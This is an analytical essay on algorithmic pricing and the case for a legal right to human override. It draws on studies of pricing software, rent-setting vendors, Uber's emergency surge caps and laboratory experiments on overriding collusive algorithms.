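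The value of the cut depends on how long the rival takes to respond. If the rival reviews its prices once a week, the first seller earns an extra $775 before the rival responds. After that, the seller earns $12.50 a week less than it would have at $60, so it stays ahead for more than a year. If the rival's software matches the cut within an hour, the seller earns only an extra $4.61 and is worse off by the end of the week. Instant matching therefore removes the seller's reason to cut its price, even though a promise to match any price sounds competitive.

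For buyers, however, matching would spread the benefit of an override. If an employee cut the price to $55 anyway, the other seller would soon match it, and consumer surplus would rise from $800 to $1,012.50 a week. That could remove part of the harm across the whole market. The employer would lose only $12.50 a week, but it would still have no commercial reason to make the cut.

Brown and MacKay (2021), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from five large online retailers. Two changed prices within the hour, one daily, and two weekly. The fast retailers reacted quickly to the slow ones' price changes. For the same products, the daily retailer charged about 10 percent more than the fastest, and the weekly ones about 30 percent more. Brown and MacKay's explanation is that a slow retailer gains little from setting a low price because it expects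 the fast one to undercut it. Their model implies that these differences in speed raised average prices by 5.2 percent and lowered consumer surplus by 4.1 percent, compared with a market where all five set prices at the same moment. These estimates come from a simulation, because nobody has observed these retailers without their software.

Anyone comparing prices in this market would probably blame the weekly retailers, which charged the most, and overlook the fast retailer whose reactions kept their prices high.

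Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, show that one seller's software can raise prices even when its rival cares only about immediate profit. Suppose that, in the two-seller example, the slow seller sets its price once a week. The fast seller's software charges $60 if the slow seller does, and otherwise undercuts it after a quarter of the week. The slow seller earns $800 a week by charging $60. If it charges $59.99 instead, it takes the whole market for the first quarter of the week, earning about $400, and then sells nothing until the next week. The slow seller does better at $60 whenever the software responds in less than half a week.

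For this to last, the fast seller also has to leave its rule alone, since it would always be tempted to undercut a rival that charges $60. Brown and MacKay call this "commitment", and vendors sell it as convenience, with slogans such as "set it and forget it". In their model, the fast seller can earn more than its share of what the two would earn by colluding, and buyers can be worse off than under collusion. If the slow seller overrides its own price, it sets off the undercutting and loses profit. Replacing one day's price leaves the fast seller's rule in place, so a lasting remedy has to change that rule.

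### Evidence from petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had no list of the stations that had bought it, so they looked for abrupt changes in pricing behaviour, such as a jump in how often a station changed its price. They found most of these changes around the time the software arrived. A station might also adopt software because its local market is changing, which would affect its profit margins anyway. To separate the software's effect from the market's, the team used adoption decisions by each brand's headquarters, which depend much less on conditions around a single station.

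Adopting automated pricing raised margins at fuel stations, but not at those with no local competitor. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them adopted it. Better forecasting alone should also help stations without competitors, so the pattern suggests weaker competition. In the team's 2020 working paper, margins rose 28 percent in two-station markets where both had adopted. Because the margin is a small part of the pump price, the price per litre rose by a far smaller percentage.

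The result does not show whether the stations' software learned to collude or, as Brown and MacKay suggest, both stations committed to rules that react to each other. Margins might fall again if one station stopped using the software, since adoption by only one station had no effect on them, but Assad and colleagues did not study stations that dropped it.

A 2025 study by Byrne and co-authors, summarised by Brown and MacKay, followed a petrol retailer that, after a legal settlement, could no longer quickly observe and respond to rivals' prices. The resulting difference in speed between the retailers raised prices. Mandatory human review could therefore raise prices if it slows down one seller but not its rivals.

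Evidence from other industries is broader but less precise. Adams, Fang, Liu and Wang (2026), whom Fish and colleagues cite, found that markups grew faster at firms that had adopted AI pricing. Markups can also grow because costs fall or products improve, so this finding alone does not show that buyers were worse off.

### A shared vendor

Many of the German stations bought their software from one company, a2i Systems, according to Harrington (2024). When competitors use the same vendor, the vendor can affect prices across a market even if its clients never communicate. A customer who leaves one client over a high price often goes to another, so a vendor whose software takes all its clients into account has less reason to keep any single price low. The vendor may also pool its clients' private data, as the US government alleged RealPage did.

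In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim (2024) combined data on American apartment buildings from 2005 to 2019 with hand-collected records of which management companies used pricing software. Rents in buildings with the software rose more in booms and fell more in downturns than rents in other buildings in the same market, which is what better forecasting would produce. But rents were also higher where more buildings used the software, including in buildings that did not use it. A model in which users of the software set rents jointly fitted the data better than one in which each maximised its own profit. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination cost renters $25 a month per apartment, across about 4.2 million apartments.

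The White House Council of Economic Advisers reached a higher figure in December 2024. It estimated that renters in buildings using the software overpaid by an average of $70 a month in 2023, or $3.8 billion in total, which implies about 4.5 million apartments. The two estimates therefore involve roughly the same number of renters and differ mainly in how much each one overpaid.

RealPage denies that its software inflates rents. It has argued that the software also recommends reductions, that landlords can reject its advice, and that a housing shortage causes high rents. The shortage is hard to rule out as a partial cause, because landlords have the most to gain from pricing software in cities where demand is already strong. Both estimates also depend on a model of what rents would have been without coordination, which nobody can observe.

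A property manager would have trouble noticing this kind of harm. She would compare a recommended rent with rents in similar buildings nearby, and if those buildings use the same software, the recommendation will look normal. Overriding it would help mainly her own tenants, because a nearly full building cannot take many tenants from its competitors, so they would have little reason to lower their rents too. Taking $70 a month off the rent of 200 apartments would also cost the landlord $168,000 a year.

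### Prices fitted to the buyer

Personalised pricing does not require sellers to coordinate, because the software tailors each price to one buyer. For a buyer whose price elasticity is −*e*, the most profitable price is *c* × *e* / (*e* − 1), where *c* is the unit cost. If a product costs $60 to supply, the software charges $80 to a buyer with an *e* of 4 and $120 to a buyer with an *e* of 2.

Field studies of personalised pricing found that it can lower consumer surplus even when most buyers pay less. An employee who checks quotes one at a time would find each one plausible, and the average price might not have changed. To see the problem, she would need the full range of prices and what each buyer would otherwise have paid.

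Delta Air Lines announced in 2025 that it uses generative AI to set some domestic fares, and Virgin Atlantic has adopted a similar tool. Delta told US senators that it does not use passengers' personal data to set fares. A passenger who sees a fare rise between two searches cannot tell whether the software responded to demand for the flight or to information about her.

Lowering a personalised price removes the harm to the buyer who would have paid it, even if rivals do nothing. If the software quotes $120 and a person lowers the price to $80, the buyer saves $40. But the next buyer gets a new quote from the same model, so buyers as a group are still harmed unless someone changes the model or limits its prices.

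### Errors and runaway feedback

Sometimes pricing software sets a price that benefits nobody, including the seller. In 2011, two Amazon sellers of the same book about flies each set their price by a rule based on the other's. According to Brown and MacKay, one charged 0.9983 times its rival's price, and the other charged 1.270589 times the first seller's. Each rule made sense by itself, since one seller wanted to be slightly cheaper and the other was content to charge more. Together, the rules multiplied the price by about 1.27 each time both sellers updated. At that rate, a $100 price reaches about $24 million after 52 rounds, which is roughly where the book ended up.

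Buyers were worse off even if nobody paid that price, because a reader willing to spend $100 could no longer buy the book from either seller. A person would have spotted the error at a glance, but if one seller had reset its price to $100 and left both pricing rules running, the price would have passed $1,000 again after ten rounds. A maximum price would have ended the climb for good, as would a multiplier small enough that the product of the two was 1 or less.

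This kind of feedback can raise prices without making them absurd. *How language model agents reshape price competition* describes an experiment in which a language-model agent competed with a simple rule that raised its price by one step after a sale and lowered it by one step after a period without sales. From the third period, the agent matched the rule's price. The two sellers then split the customers, so the rule made a sale every period and kept raising its price, and the agent followed. Both reached the highest allowed price in period 21 and stayed there. A single override could reverse this climb, because if a person set the agent's price lower and kept it there, the rule would stop making sales and start lowering its price.

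Software can also set prices too high if it ignores competitors when it estimates demand. Suppose that a seller with no unit costs sells 100 − 2*p* + *r* units, where *p* is its own price and *r* is its rival's. If the two sellers happen to change their prices together, sales in its records will fall by only one unit for each extra dollar, because customers can't switch to a cheaper seller. Software that fits a line to those records will estimate demand as 100 − *p* and charge $50. If both sellers make this mistake, buyers pay the monopoly price, whereas correct estimates would have led both sellers to charge $33.33. Calvano and colleagues, who cite earlier work on such "collusion by mistake", treat it as a failure to learn and not as true collusion, since the sellers don't keep the price up by threatening to retaliate.

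For that reason an override can help both the seller and buyers here. With the rival at $50, a person who cut the price to $37.50 would raise the seller's revenue from $2,500 to $2,812.50. The cut would also give the software data its records lacked, from a period in which its own price changed and the rival's did not. But a person who looked only at past sales would be relying on the same misleading records as the software, and would have no reason to try the lower price.

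## The argument for requiring a human override

The case for a legal right to override a pricing algorithm has five premises:

1. Some automated prices leave buyers worse off.
2. A person can recognise some of those prices.
3. Someone with the power to replace them has a reason to do so.
4. Sellers and software vendors will not guarantee that power by themselves.
5. A legal right would guarantee it.

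Different advocates defend different parts of the argument. Consumer groups have concentrated on the harm, while American nurses have asked for an explicit right to override software, though for medical decisions rather than prices. The premises also have to fit together, because a customer's objection leads to an override only if something connects it to a manager who could change the price.

### 1. Some automated prices leave buyers worse off

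In testimony to a US Senate committee, Hepner (2026) argued that sellers can detect a buyer's need, or even desperation, and price accordingly. Hepner repeated a warning by former Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Lina Khan that airlines may charge more to people travelling to a funeral. Hepner also cited a January 2025 FTC staff report, which described how sellers may show new parents more expensive baby thermometers because of when they shop or because they chose rushed delivery.

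These warnings are about what sellers may do, not what anyone paid. Much automated pricing also helps buyers. At ZipRecruiter, most employers would have paid less under personalised prices than under the most profitable single price. But the premise holds if only some prices are harmful, and a person can override those without changing the rest. The studies of German petrol stations and American rents found signs of harmful prices in real markets.

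### 2. A person can recognise some of them

People can spot obvious pricing errors, such as a $24 million price for a book about flies, and they know things that the software has no data on. During the London Bridge attack of June 2017, Uber's software detected only that many people wanted cars. According to International Business Times, Uber turned off surge pricing near the bridge when it began hearing about the attack from the BBC.

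Collusive prices and inflated rents usually look ordinary, so people may not notice them. An advocate can answer that a seller or regulator could compare prices across the market and alert someone to the suspicious ones. That answer is reasonable, but how well the right to an override protects consumers would then depend on how well the alerts work.

### 3. Someone with the power to act has a reason to act

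This is the weakest premise, and whether it holds depends on who has the right.

| Holder | Knows | Wants | Can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's own staff | Costs, stock and local events | Profit and a good reputation for the company | Change the price at once |
| Business using a vendor's software | Its own costs and customers, but not rivals' private data | Its own profit | Reject a recommendation, if the vendor makes that practical |
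| Customer | Her own need and the price on her screen | A lower price | Refuse, complain or buy elsewhere |
| Regulator | Whatever it can observe or make sellers disclose | Protection for buyers, and public approval | Limit the prices of many sellers at once |

The seller's own staff can act fastest, but their employer pays them to raise profit. In a market with demand of 100 − *P* and a unit cost of $20, the most profitable price is $60. If the software mistakenly charges $70, a manager who changes the price to $60 raises profit from $1,500 to $1,600 and consumer surplus from $450 to $800. If the software charges $50, she has the same reason to change the price to $60, but doing so lowers consumer surplus from $1,250 to $800. A right to override with no conditions attached permits both changes. If the software already charges $60, she has no commercial reason to change the price, although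 a cut to $40 would raise consumer surplus by $1,000.

Her interests and the buyers' do align when the software overcharges by mistake. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) analyses software that ignores competitors' prices, paired with an analyst who matches any lower competitor price. In the earlier example, where such software charged $50, the seller earns $2,000 if its rival charges $40. Matching the rival brings in $2,400 and saves each buyer $10. But if the software charges $35 and the rival $20, matching cuts revenue from $1,750 to $1,600, so an analyst who cares about revenue should leave the price alone.

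Business research generally judges overrides by what they earn the seller. By this standard, a manager who cut a profitable price to help buyers would usually seem to have made a mistake. CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026) summarises work by Maxime Cohen and co-authors on when human review improves pricing performance and when it backfires. An override changes the sales data the software learns from, so it affects later recommendations as well as the current price.

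The FTC's lawsuit against Amazon alleges that the company could turn its pricing software off at will and did so for its own benefit. Amazon began testing the algorithm, known internally as Project Nessie, in 2010. The software allegedly raised prices on products where other online stores were likely to follow, and kept the higher prices once they did. The complaint, quoted by GeekWire, puts the excess profit at more than $1 billion. Insurance Journal (2023) reported the FTC's further allegation that Amazon paused Nessie during its Prime Day sales and the holiday season, when the company was attracting more attention, and later turned it back on and ran it more widely. Amazon spokesman Tim Doyle says the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" a tool meant to stop price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low.

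A business using a vendor's software may want a different price from the one the vendor recommends. *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers* finds that a hotel-pricing adviser has an incentive to exaggerate its recommendations, because managers who find price changes burdensome will otherwise ignore them. An override lets the hotel correct the exaggeration. But the study estimates that hotels would earn more if they let the adviser set prices entirely, so a manager's corrections do not necessarily increase a hotel's earnings.

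A vendor shared by competitors may steer them towards prices that raise their joint profit, a risk that Fisher (2025) also describes. Each client then has a reason not to override the vendor, because it gains from high prices as long as the others keep to them. But each client could also gain by undercutting the others, at least until they respond. This temptation makes cartels unstable, and protecting a client's freedom to reject the vendor's price lets the client act on it. In the laboratory markets of *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants often gave in to the temptation and overrode an algorithm's collusive suggestions. The temptation is weaker for a landlord whose building is nearly full.

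Customers have the strongest reason to want a lower price but the least power to get one, and they rarely know what others pay. Consumer Reports found in June 2026 that Uber fares for the same trip varied by as much as 42.4 percent, according to Jalopnik's *Uber's Rising Rideshare Fares Aren't Helping Its Drivers With Inflation* (2026). But a customer who could choose the fallback price would have a reason to override every price, even a fair one. A workable right for customers would have to be narrower, such as a right to pay what other buyers pay or to have a person review the price.

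Consumer advocates have mostly asked for disclosure and limits on data use rather than a human override. The Electronic Privacy Information Center and other groups asked the FTC to make companies tell consumers when they use surveillance pricing (EPIC, 2026). The Center for American Progress's *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* (2026) recommends that the FTC go beyond disclosure, limit harmful uses of personal data and give consumers "meaningful control" over how sellers use their information to set prices. But control over data does not guarantee a better price, as Dubé and Misra found with ZipRecruiter's data.

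Lindsay Owens objects to relying on customers at all, saying in Groundwork Collaborative's *Groundwork's President and CEO Reacts to FTC's New Personalized Pricing Enforcement Proposal* that it "shouldn't be on consumers to navigate the fine print" and that a disclosed price can still be unfair. Her objection applies equally to a right of appeal, and most strongly to the people who need one most, since someone running from an attack has no time to contest a fare.

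A regulator can act for buyers without losing profit, and it can bind every seller in a market, so no seller has to cut its price alone and risk retaliation. But it knows much less than the seller about minute-to-minute costs and demand, and it seldom looks at individual prices, so regulators tend to set limits in advance. The Indian state of Uttar Pradesh has proposed capping peak ride-hailing fares at 50 percent above the base fare, according to The Times of Bengal's *Taking Ola or Uber in UP?* (2026). This is a price limit, not an override, because nobody would examine a particular passenger's fare. A regulator may also like a cap because it is popular, even if it leaves riders waiting longer.

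None of the four holders combines the knowledge, the motive and the power. The premise holds on its own when the software's price also hurts the seller, or when a client wants to undercut its rivals. In other cases, the person who holds the override needs a reason to use it, such as a legal duty or the prospect of public anger.

### Uber's overrides in emergencies

The case for override is clearest in emergencies. Surge pricing multiplies fares when riders outnumber drivers, and a person following the news can tell whether the cause is a terrorist attack or a busy Saturday night. Uber has also had strong reasons to intervene, because critics and officials notice when it doesn't.

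Uber's policy of capping fares in emergencies grew out of Hurricane Sandy in 2012, after which critics accused the company of price gouging. An article in Fortune (2012) predicted that Uber would write a disaster playbook under which local managers could work with headquarters to declare an emergency. *Emergency in New York?* (Snyder, 2014) reported that in July 2014 Uber agreed with New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, to cap fares during emergencies and said it would apply a similar policy nationally. The cap depended on fares over the preceding 60 days, according to Fox Business.

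A declared emergency makes it easy to decide when to limit prices. Before a blizzard in January 2015, Uber announced that it would cap fares at 2.8 times the normal price in New York and 2.9 times in Boston, while Lyft, its main American competitor, set its cap at double (Fortune, 2015). The following month, Uber's cap took effect in Virginia when the state declared an emergency, according to Uber's *Severe Weather Update* (2015). Attacks come without a declaration, so someone at the company has to notice them and decide whether to limit prices.

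In December 2014, Uber fares in Sydney reportedly rose fourfold as people fled the area around a café where a gunman held hostages. Uber at first decided to leave the surge in place. "Surge pricing only remains in place to encourage more drivers to come online", a spokesperson told CNNMoney (2014). After a backlash on social media, the company made rides out of the city centre free and refunded earlier passengers.

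The London Bridge attack, which began shortly after 10 p.m., has the best-documented timeline. According to Snopes (2017), the police first tweeted an advisory at 10:28, the ambulance service's emergency planners warned people to avoid the area at 10:37, and Uber says it suspended surge pricing nearby at 10:50. Uber stressed that it had acted before the first police statement, but that is true only of the statement on the police website, which appeared at 3:58 a.m. The suspension covered all of central London by 11:40, according to the BBC's *Uber has refunded passengers after London Bridge terror attack*. HuffPost reported that fares appeared inflated for as long as two hours and that many had more than doubled.

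In London, Uber's local office made the override decision, and its general manager signed the public statement, *London Bridge Attack* (Elvidge, 2017). In September 2018, Uber moved such decisions from local offices to a Global Security Center that monitors conditions around the clock, according to Engadget's *Uber pledges to cap trip pricing during major emergencies* (2018). Riders could report an emergency through the app if no cap had taken effect. Uber's current policy assigns these decisions to four regional centres, each of which "may immediately cap trip pricing in the area".

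Overrides were still delayed after the decision was centralised. After a shooting in downtown Seattle at about 5 p.m. in January 2020, fares on Uber and Lyft reached five times the normal level. GeekWire reported that Uber turned off the surge within roughly a mile of the scene at around 6 p.m. In March 2023, a failure of Sydney's train network stranded commuters, and Uber says the state transport agency did not tell it about the outage until "well after it began" (full text in 10 Play's *Statement From Uber On Surge Pricing*). Uber had good reason to act in both cases, but many people saw the software's price before a person replaced it.

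Refunds covered part of that gap. After the London Bridge attack, Uber made rides from the affected area free. After the Brooklyn subway shooting of April 2022, it disabled surge pricing in the neighbourhood, capped fares across New York City and promised to work on refunding unintended charges, according to Davalos (2022), in *Uber and Lyft halt surge pricing after New York City shooting*. After the Sydney train outage, Uber refunded only what riders had paid above the cap, and promised to do so within 48 hours. Refunds do not help people who walked because they could not afford the fare.

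The New Republic's *Uber's Prices Surged in Sydney During the Hostage Crisis* (2014) defended the surge with the usual argument that higher fares bring out more drivers, but conceded that the rich would get home more easily than the poor. Uber then avoided this trade-off by making rides out of central Sydney free while still paying drivers the higher rate. After a bombing in New York in December 2017, the company again refunded riders and let drivers keep their surge earnings, as it told VICE News for *Uber and Lyft jack prices in NYC after bombing* (2017). Uber bore the cost, which a company can do for an evening but not every day.

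Public anger was much of the reason for these overrides. A fare that is 5 percent too high on an ordinary Tuesday will not cause an outcry, so Uber's record in emergencies is weak evidence of whether its staff would correct such a fare.

### 4. Sellers and vendors will not guarantee the power by themselves

Many sellers already have a human override. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, several of whom work at Zalando, write that pricing systems often require human oversight and let managers adjust or override the prices. If businesses want an override and vendors sell it, a law seems unnecessary.

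The best reply is that sellers keep override power for their own purposes and can stop using it whenever they like. The FTC complaint against Amazon has a heading that includes the words "Amazon Can Turn It Back On Today" (FTC). Vendors may prefer clients who accept their price recommendations, and the US government alleged that RealPage made rejecting a recommendation more work than accepting it. Even Uber's emergency cap followed what VentureBeat called governmental pressure, in which the New York attorney general's office played a major role.

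That reply is persuasive for vendors' clients but less so for famous companies. In London, Uber suspended surge pricing without waiting for an official request, but the market did not guarantee that it would. Under Uber's published policy, riders can report a problem and may get a refund, but the company decides what counts as a major emergency.

### 5. A legal right would guarantee it

The closest model is the *Right to Override Act* (2025), a bill that Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Congress to protect health professionals who override clinical software. According to LegisTrack, a site that summarises legislation, the bill would shield them from punishment at work and require their employers to allow timely overrides. MeriTalk reported that Markey described nurses who cannot overrule a clinical program without permission. Mary Turner, president of the union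 National Nurses United, backs the bill because, she says, nurses' expertise "cannot and should not be automated" (Capitol Releases reprints her statement).

A similar right to override pricing software could protect a landlord from a vendor, or a shop assistant from a boss who punishes her for correcting an absurd price. But Turner's argument rests on nurses being advocates for their patients, which gives them a professional reason to overrule the software for the patient's sake. A pricing manager has no such commitment to buyers, so the same legal protection may leave every profitable price unchanged. An employer could also grant the right formally but make it useless by giving the manager 40,000 prices to review.

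Advocates can answer that a right to override costs little and helps wherever someone already wants to charge less, as a landlord with empty apartments might. The five premises support a right alone only in those markets. For prices that are both profitable and harmful, the law would also need to impose a duty to override, specify when it applies, and require enough staff time to carry it out.

### Reasons that do not depend on the price

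Some arguments for human control would hold even if people set prices no lower than software does. One is that buyers should be able to hold someone responsible. The London surge was automatic and, according to Snopes, nobody at Uber decided on it. The decision to end it was made at a known time and place, and a named manager defended it. Once a company can override a price, leaving it alone is also a decision. After the Sydney siege, Uber apologised for such a decision, saying "We didn't stop surge pricing immediately. This was the wrong decision" (NDTV, *Uber 'Truly Sorry' for Hiking Prices During Sydney Siege*, 2014).

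Responsibility can fall on the wrong person, however. The manager with 40,000 prices might take the blame for one she never saw, while the executives who chose the software and its goal avoid it. An accountability rule would therefore work better if it held the company and the people who set the software's limits responsible, rather than whoever was on shift.

A human decision can also come with a reason that others can dispute. When Consumer Reports asked about the varying fares, Uber attributed them to marketplace conditions "at that exact moment", which no rider can check. During the Sydney train outage, Uber explained that it had lowered the surge to make rides more affordable but kept some of it to attract drivers. Triple M's *Uber To Issue Refunds Following Price Surge During Sydney Train Outage* quotes a critic who was "absolutely disgusted" that Uber had taken advantage of the situation,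 and Uber's explanation gave him a policy to dispute. However, the explanation covers only the fallback price, and the person who chose that price may understand the software's original one no better than the customer does.

The last argument is that people can handle cases that nobody foresaw. Engineers can reduce the software's disadvantage by giving it more information. During the Seattle shooting, Google's Maps app notified people nearby while human staff still had to deal with the surge pricing. A pricing system could in principle use the same kind of alert, but such alerts cover only events that someone thought to include.

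In January 2017, New York taxi drivers stopped serving JFK airport for an hour to protest against President Trump's travel ban, and Uber turned off surge pricing there. Uber's emergency policy covered disasters but not strikes. The company said it wanted to avoid profiting from the protest, but critics saw an attempt to break the strike, and a campaign to delete the app spread on Twitter, as Fortune (2017) reported. In this case, lowering the price caused the offence. Software that used only supply and demand could not have accounted for that risk, and the people who did consider it may have judged it badly.

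## What happens to prices when people can override the software

Reporters and officials were usually watching when Uber's staff overrode its software. Researchers have studied less publicized decisions, using laboratory markets, field experiments at an online retailer, hotel records and simulations. Most of them asked whether overrides make money for the seller, but readers can also learn a good deal about buyers from the prices and sales they recorded.

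*Human-in-the-Loop Contextual Bandits for Short-Term Rental Dynamic Pricing* (2026) models a person who accepts the software's price with probability *p* and otherwise sets her own. Suppose the software recommends $120 a night for a holiday apartment, the owner would charge $100, and she accepts 80 percent of recommendations. The average price is 0.8 × $120 + 0.2 × $100 = $116. Her overrides lower the average by $4, which is the share of recommendations she overrides (20 percent) multiplied by the $20 gap between her price and the software's. If she preferred $140, her overrides would raise the average by $4.

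This calculation assumes that nobody reacts. In a real market, a rival may respond to an override, and the software may recommend a different price next time. An experiment with colluding software shows how much these reactions can matter.

### Overriding an algorithm that colludes

For *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Hans-Theo Normann and three co-authors recruited 300 people to play competing sellers in laboratories in Düsseldorf and Potsdam. They used the market from Werner's experiment, with two sellers and 60 simulated consumers who would pay up to 4. Participants played five games, and after each period a game had a 95 percent chance of continuing.

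A hundred participants set every price themselves. Another hundred could hand their pricing to an algorithm at the start of each game, but could not take it back until the game ended. The remaining hundred could choose to receive the algorithm's advice as a price already filled in on the screen, which they could override in any period.

The algorithm had learned a simple strategy by playing against itself. It charges 4 if both sellers charged 4 or both charged 1 in the previous period, and otherwise charges 1. When both sellers charge 4, each earns 120 per period. A seller who cuts to 3 wins all the customers and earns 180, but the algorithm charges 1 in the next period, and if the seller does too, each earns 30. The cut brings in 210 over the two periods, compared with 240 from staying at 4. Two copies of the algorithm therefore keep the price at 4 for the whole game.

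The researchers expected access to this algorithm to raise prices. The table shows the average market price, which is the lower of the two sellers' prices.

| What participants could do | All five games | First game | Last game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set prices themselves | 2.77 | 2.52 | 3.12 |
| Hand pricing to the algorithm | 2.95 | 3.16 | 2.72 |
| Take its advice and override it | 2.21 | 2.09 | 2.22 |

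When people could override the algorithm's advice, the price was 0.56 lower than when they had no algorithm. Each consumer would have paid up to 4, so the lower price raised consumer surplus by roughly 45 percent. Full delegation to the algorithm raised prices in the first game and lowered them in the last, and the overall difference was not statistically significant.

### Why the overrides broke the collusion

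Participants were more likely to use software that they could override. On average, 82 percent chose to receive the advice, while 53 percent of those offered full delegation accepted it. But many who received the advice did not follow it. When the algorithm recommended 4, between 21 and 50 percent of participants charged something else, depending on the game, and those who deviated charged 2.21 less on average. A single price cut was enough to change the next recommendation to 1.

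Returning to 4 required both sellers to charge 1 in the same period, but people advised to charge 1 charged more 32 to 43 percent of the time, on average by 1.66. Suppose one seller cuts her price to 3, and the software then advises both sellers to charge 1. Her rival does so, but she thinks 1 is far too low and charges 3 again. Consumers buy from the rival at 1. Because the two prices differ, the software recommends 1 for another period, so her override keeps the market price low.

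If people had followed the advice, these stretches of low recommendations would have lasted about one period each. They lasted 1.9 periods on average, and 3.1 in markets where only one seller took the advice. In some markets, the first stretch lasted 21 periods.

People in the comparison group, who set their own prices, gradually learned to collude, which raised their average price from 2.52 to 3.12. The algorithm's advice appears to have disrupted that learning, so the gap in the last game partly reflects how well the comparison group had learned to keep prices high.

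Full delegation kept the price at 4, but it failed for a different reason. After the first game, both sellers delegated in only about a quarter of markets. In 127 markets, only one seller delegated. In more than a third of these, the person pricing by hand undercut the algorithm, charged 1 in the next period so that it would return to 4, and then undercut it again. At best this earned the person 105 per period instead of 120. The sellers who had delegated earned only 21 per period against these opponents and 90 against the others, which gave them a good reason not to delegate again.

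The researchers doubt that participants misunderstood the algorithm, because participants had practised against it and seen figures on its past performance. They think many participants cared more about beating their opponent than about their own earnings.

In this experiment, buyers gained from overrides by people who were not trying to help them. The gain also depended on the algorithm's unforgiving rule. An algorithm that returned to a price of 4 after one period, whatever the sellers charged in the meantime, would probably have restored the high price sooner. Real sellers also have more than six prices to choose from, usually face more than one competitor, and may lose their jobs for sacrificing profit to beat a rival.

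### Overrides that nobody uses

Other work suggests that one person pricing by hand can destabilise collusion among several algorithms and bring prices down. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) analyses a model in which AI agents choose strategies that are best responses to one another, while one or more people set prices manually. The people use a no-regret strategy, which in the long run earns them about as much as the best single fixed price would have. In this model, several such people push prices closer to the competitive level than one does. The result is less certain if the AI agents expect some sellers to defect, because the form of collusion then changes.

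Most theories of algorithmic pricing leave out the managers who supervise the software. Normann's team cites a few exceptions, including Leisten (2024), whose model, like those of Brown and MacKay, is about commitment to a pricing rule.

In the two-seller example with a fast and a slow seller, the price stayed at $60 only because the fast seller left its rule alone. Suppose the fast seller's manager can override that rule. Once the slow seller has set its price for the week, she can charge $59.99, take the whole market and earn about $1,600 instead of $800. A slow seller who expects this has no reason to charge $60, so the high price collapses.

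The price holds only if an override would cost the manager more than the $800 she stands to gain, perhaps because the vendor makes overrides difficult or the slow seller would retaliate in later weeks. By this reasoning, a law that made overrides easier could lower prices even if nobody overrode the software. No experiment has tested that effect separately.

### Algorithm aversion

Algorithm aversion is people's reluctance to rely on algorithms, even ones that outperform them. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in 2015 that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. In a 2017 forecasting experiment, Prahl and Van Swol found that people relied much less on an algorithm's advice after seeing it make one error, while a similar error by a human adviser had little effect.

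In 2018, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people used an imperfect algorithm more if they could adjust its forecasts, although their adjustments made the forecasts less accurate. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* found the same pattern in pricing. Participants who followed the software's advice to charge 4 and lost every customer to a cheaper rival often chose the software again in the next game but continued to reject individual prices it recommended.

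Algorithm aversion affects how often people override pricing software, but it does not determine whether they raise or lower the price. It also means that a right to override could spread the software, because sellers who would refuse to delegate completely may accept software they can overrule. In the laboratory, the extra users did not raise prices, but they might in a market where sellers usually accept the recommendation.

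### When the vendor steers the person

People can also control software by writing its rules, and the software's design can influence what they write. Hillenbrand and colleagues recruited participants online in December 2025 and analysed results from 966 of them, in 483 pairs. The two members of each pair competed to sell one unit per period at a price from 2 to 10. Before each of five games, participants used a dashboard modelled on commercial repricers to choose a starting price and two rules, one for when they had the lower price and one for when they did not. The rules then ran for 50 periods.

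Everyone could build any strategy that the dashboard allowed. The researchers varied only the help that came with it.

| Help on the dashboard | Average market price |
|---|---|
| None | 3.43 |
| Chatbot that gives neutral advice | 3.52 |
| Warning about price wars | 4.13 |
| Warning, and a chatbot that encourages profitable strategies | 4.15 |
| Warning, and a menu of three ready-made strategies | 4.26 |
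| Warning, and one button for a strategy that matches the rival's price | 5.28 |

The neutral chatbot did not significantly change prices, although 74 percent of the people who had it used it. The warning raised the price by 0.70, and adding a chatbot that repeated the message raised it no further. Prices rose most when participants got a message explaining that both sellers would earn more by starting at 10 and then copying each other's price, along with a button that set up this strategy. Even with this help, only 40 percent of strategies copied the other seller's price, compared with 8 percent when participants had no help.

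Most of the increase came from higher starting prices. Once the researchers accounted for the lower starting price in each pair, the differences between the groups were no longer significant.

The researchers also tested whether both sellers had to see the same message for prices to rise. They ran each strategy from the first game against the strategies of participants who had received no help. The average price was 3.23 when neither seller had seen a warning, 3.56 when one had, and 3.86 when one had been offered the matching button. A vendor could therefore raise prices in a market even if only some of the sellers used its dashboard.

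Buyers in this experiment always purchase exactly one unit in total, so a higher price transfers money from buyers to sellers without reducing sales. The average price therefore fully measures what buyers lose.

Hillenbrand's team argues that keeping a person in charge does not necessarily block a vendor's influence, because the vendor in this experiment influenced prices through that person. But leaving the person out could be worse for consumers. The researchers gave the same task to three language models, two of which had an optional extended reasoning mode. Llama 3.3, the oldest, set lower prices than people with no help. GLM-5 with reasoning on set the highest prices of any model or group of people in the study. In markets where both sellers used reasoning models, including pairs of different models, the average price was 5.20, about the same as for people who had the matching button.

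Participants could change their strategies only between games, so the experiment did not test overrides of individual prices. A warning about price wars might also make people less willing to override a high price, but the study cannot show whether it does.

### Discounts at Zalando

The best evidence on overrides by working managers comes from two field experiments at Zalando, which Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) report in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*. The retailer's software sets a discount for each product in each country, usually once a week, and the discount takes effect unless a person intervenes. Category managers, who specialise in areas such as men's outdoor clothing, can propose only lower prices. Other managers then approve or reject the proposals in batches that can contain thousands of products.

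Zalando's average product category contains about 39,000 products, so category managers choose a small number to override. During the period studied, their overrides covered about 7 percent of daily prices, but those products brought in 15 percent of revenue. Managers sometimes know about a fashion trend or an overstocked product before the software's data reflect it. In interviews, some also said they distrusted the software because they could not see how it set prices.

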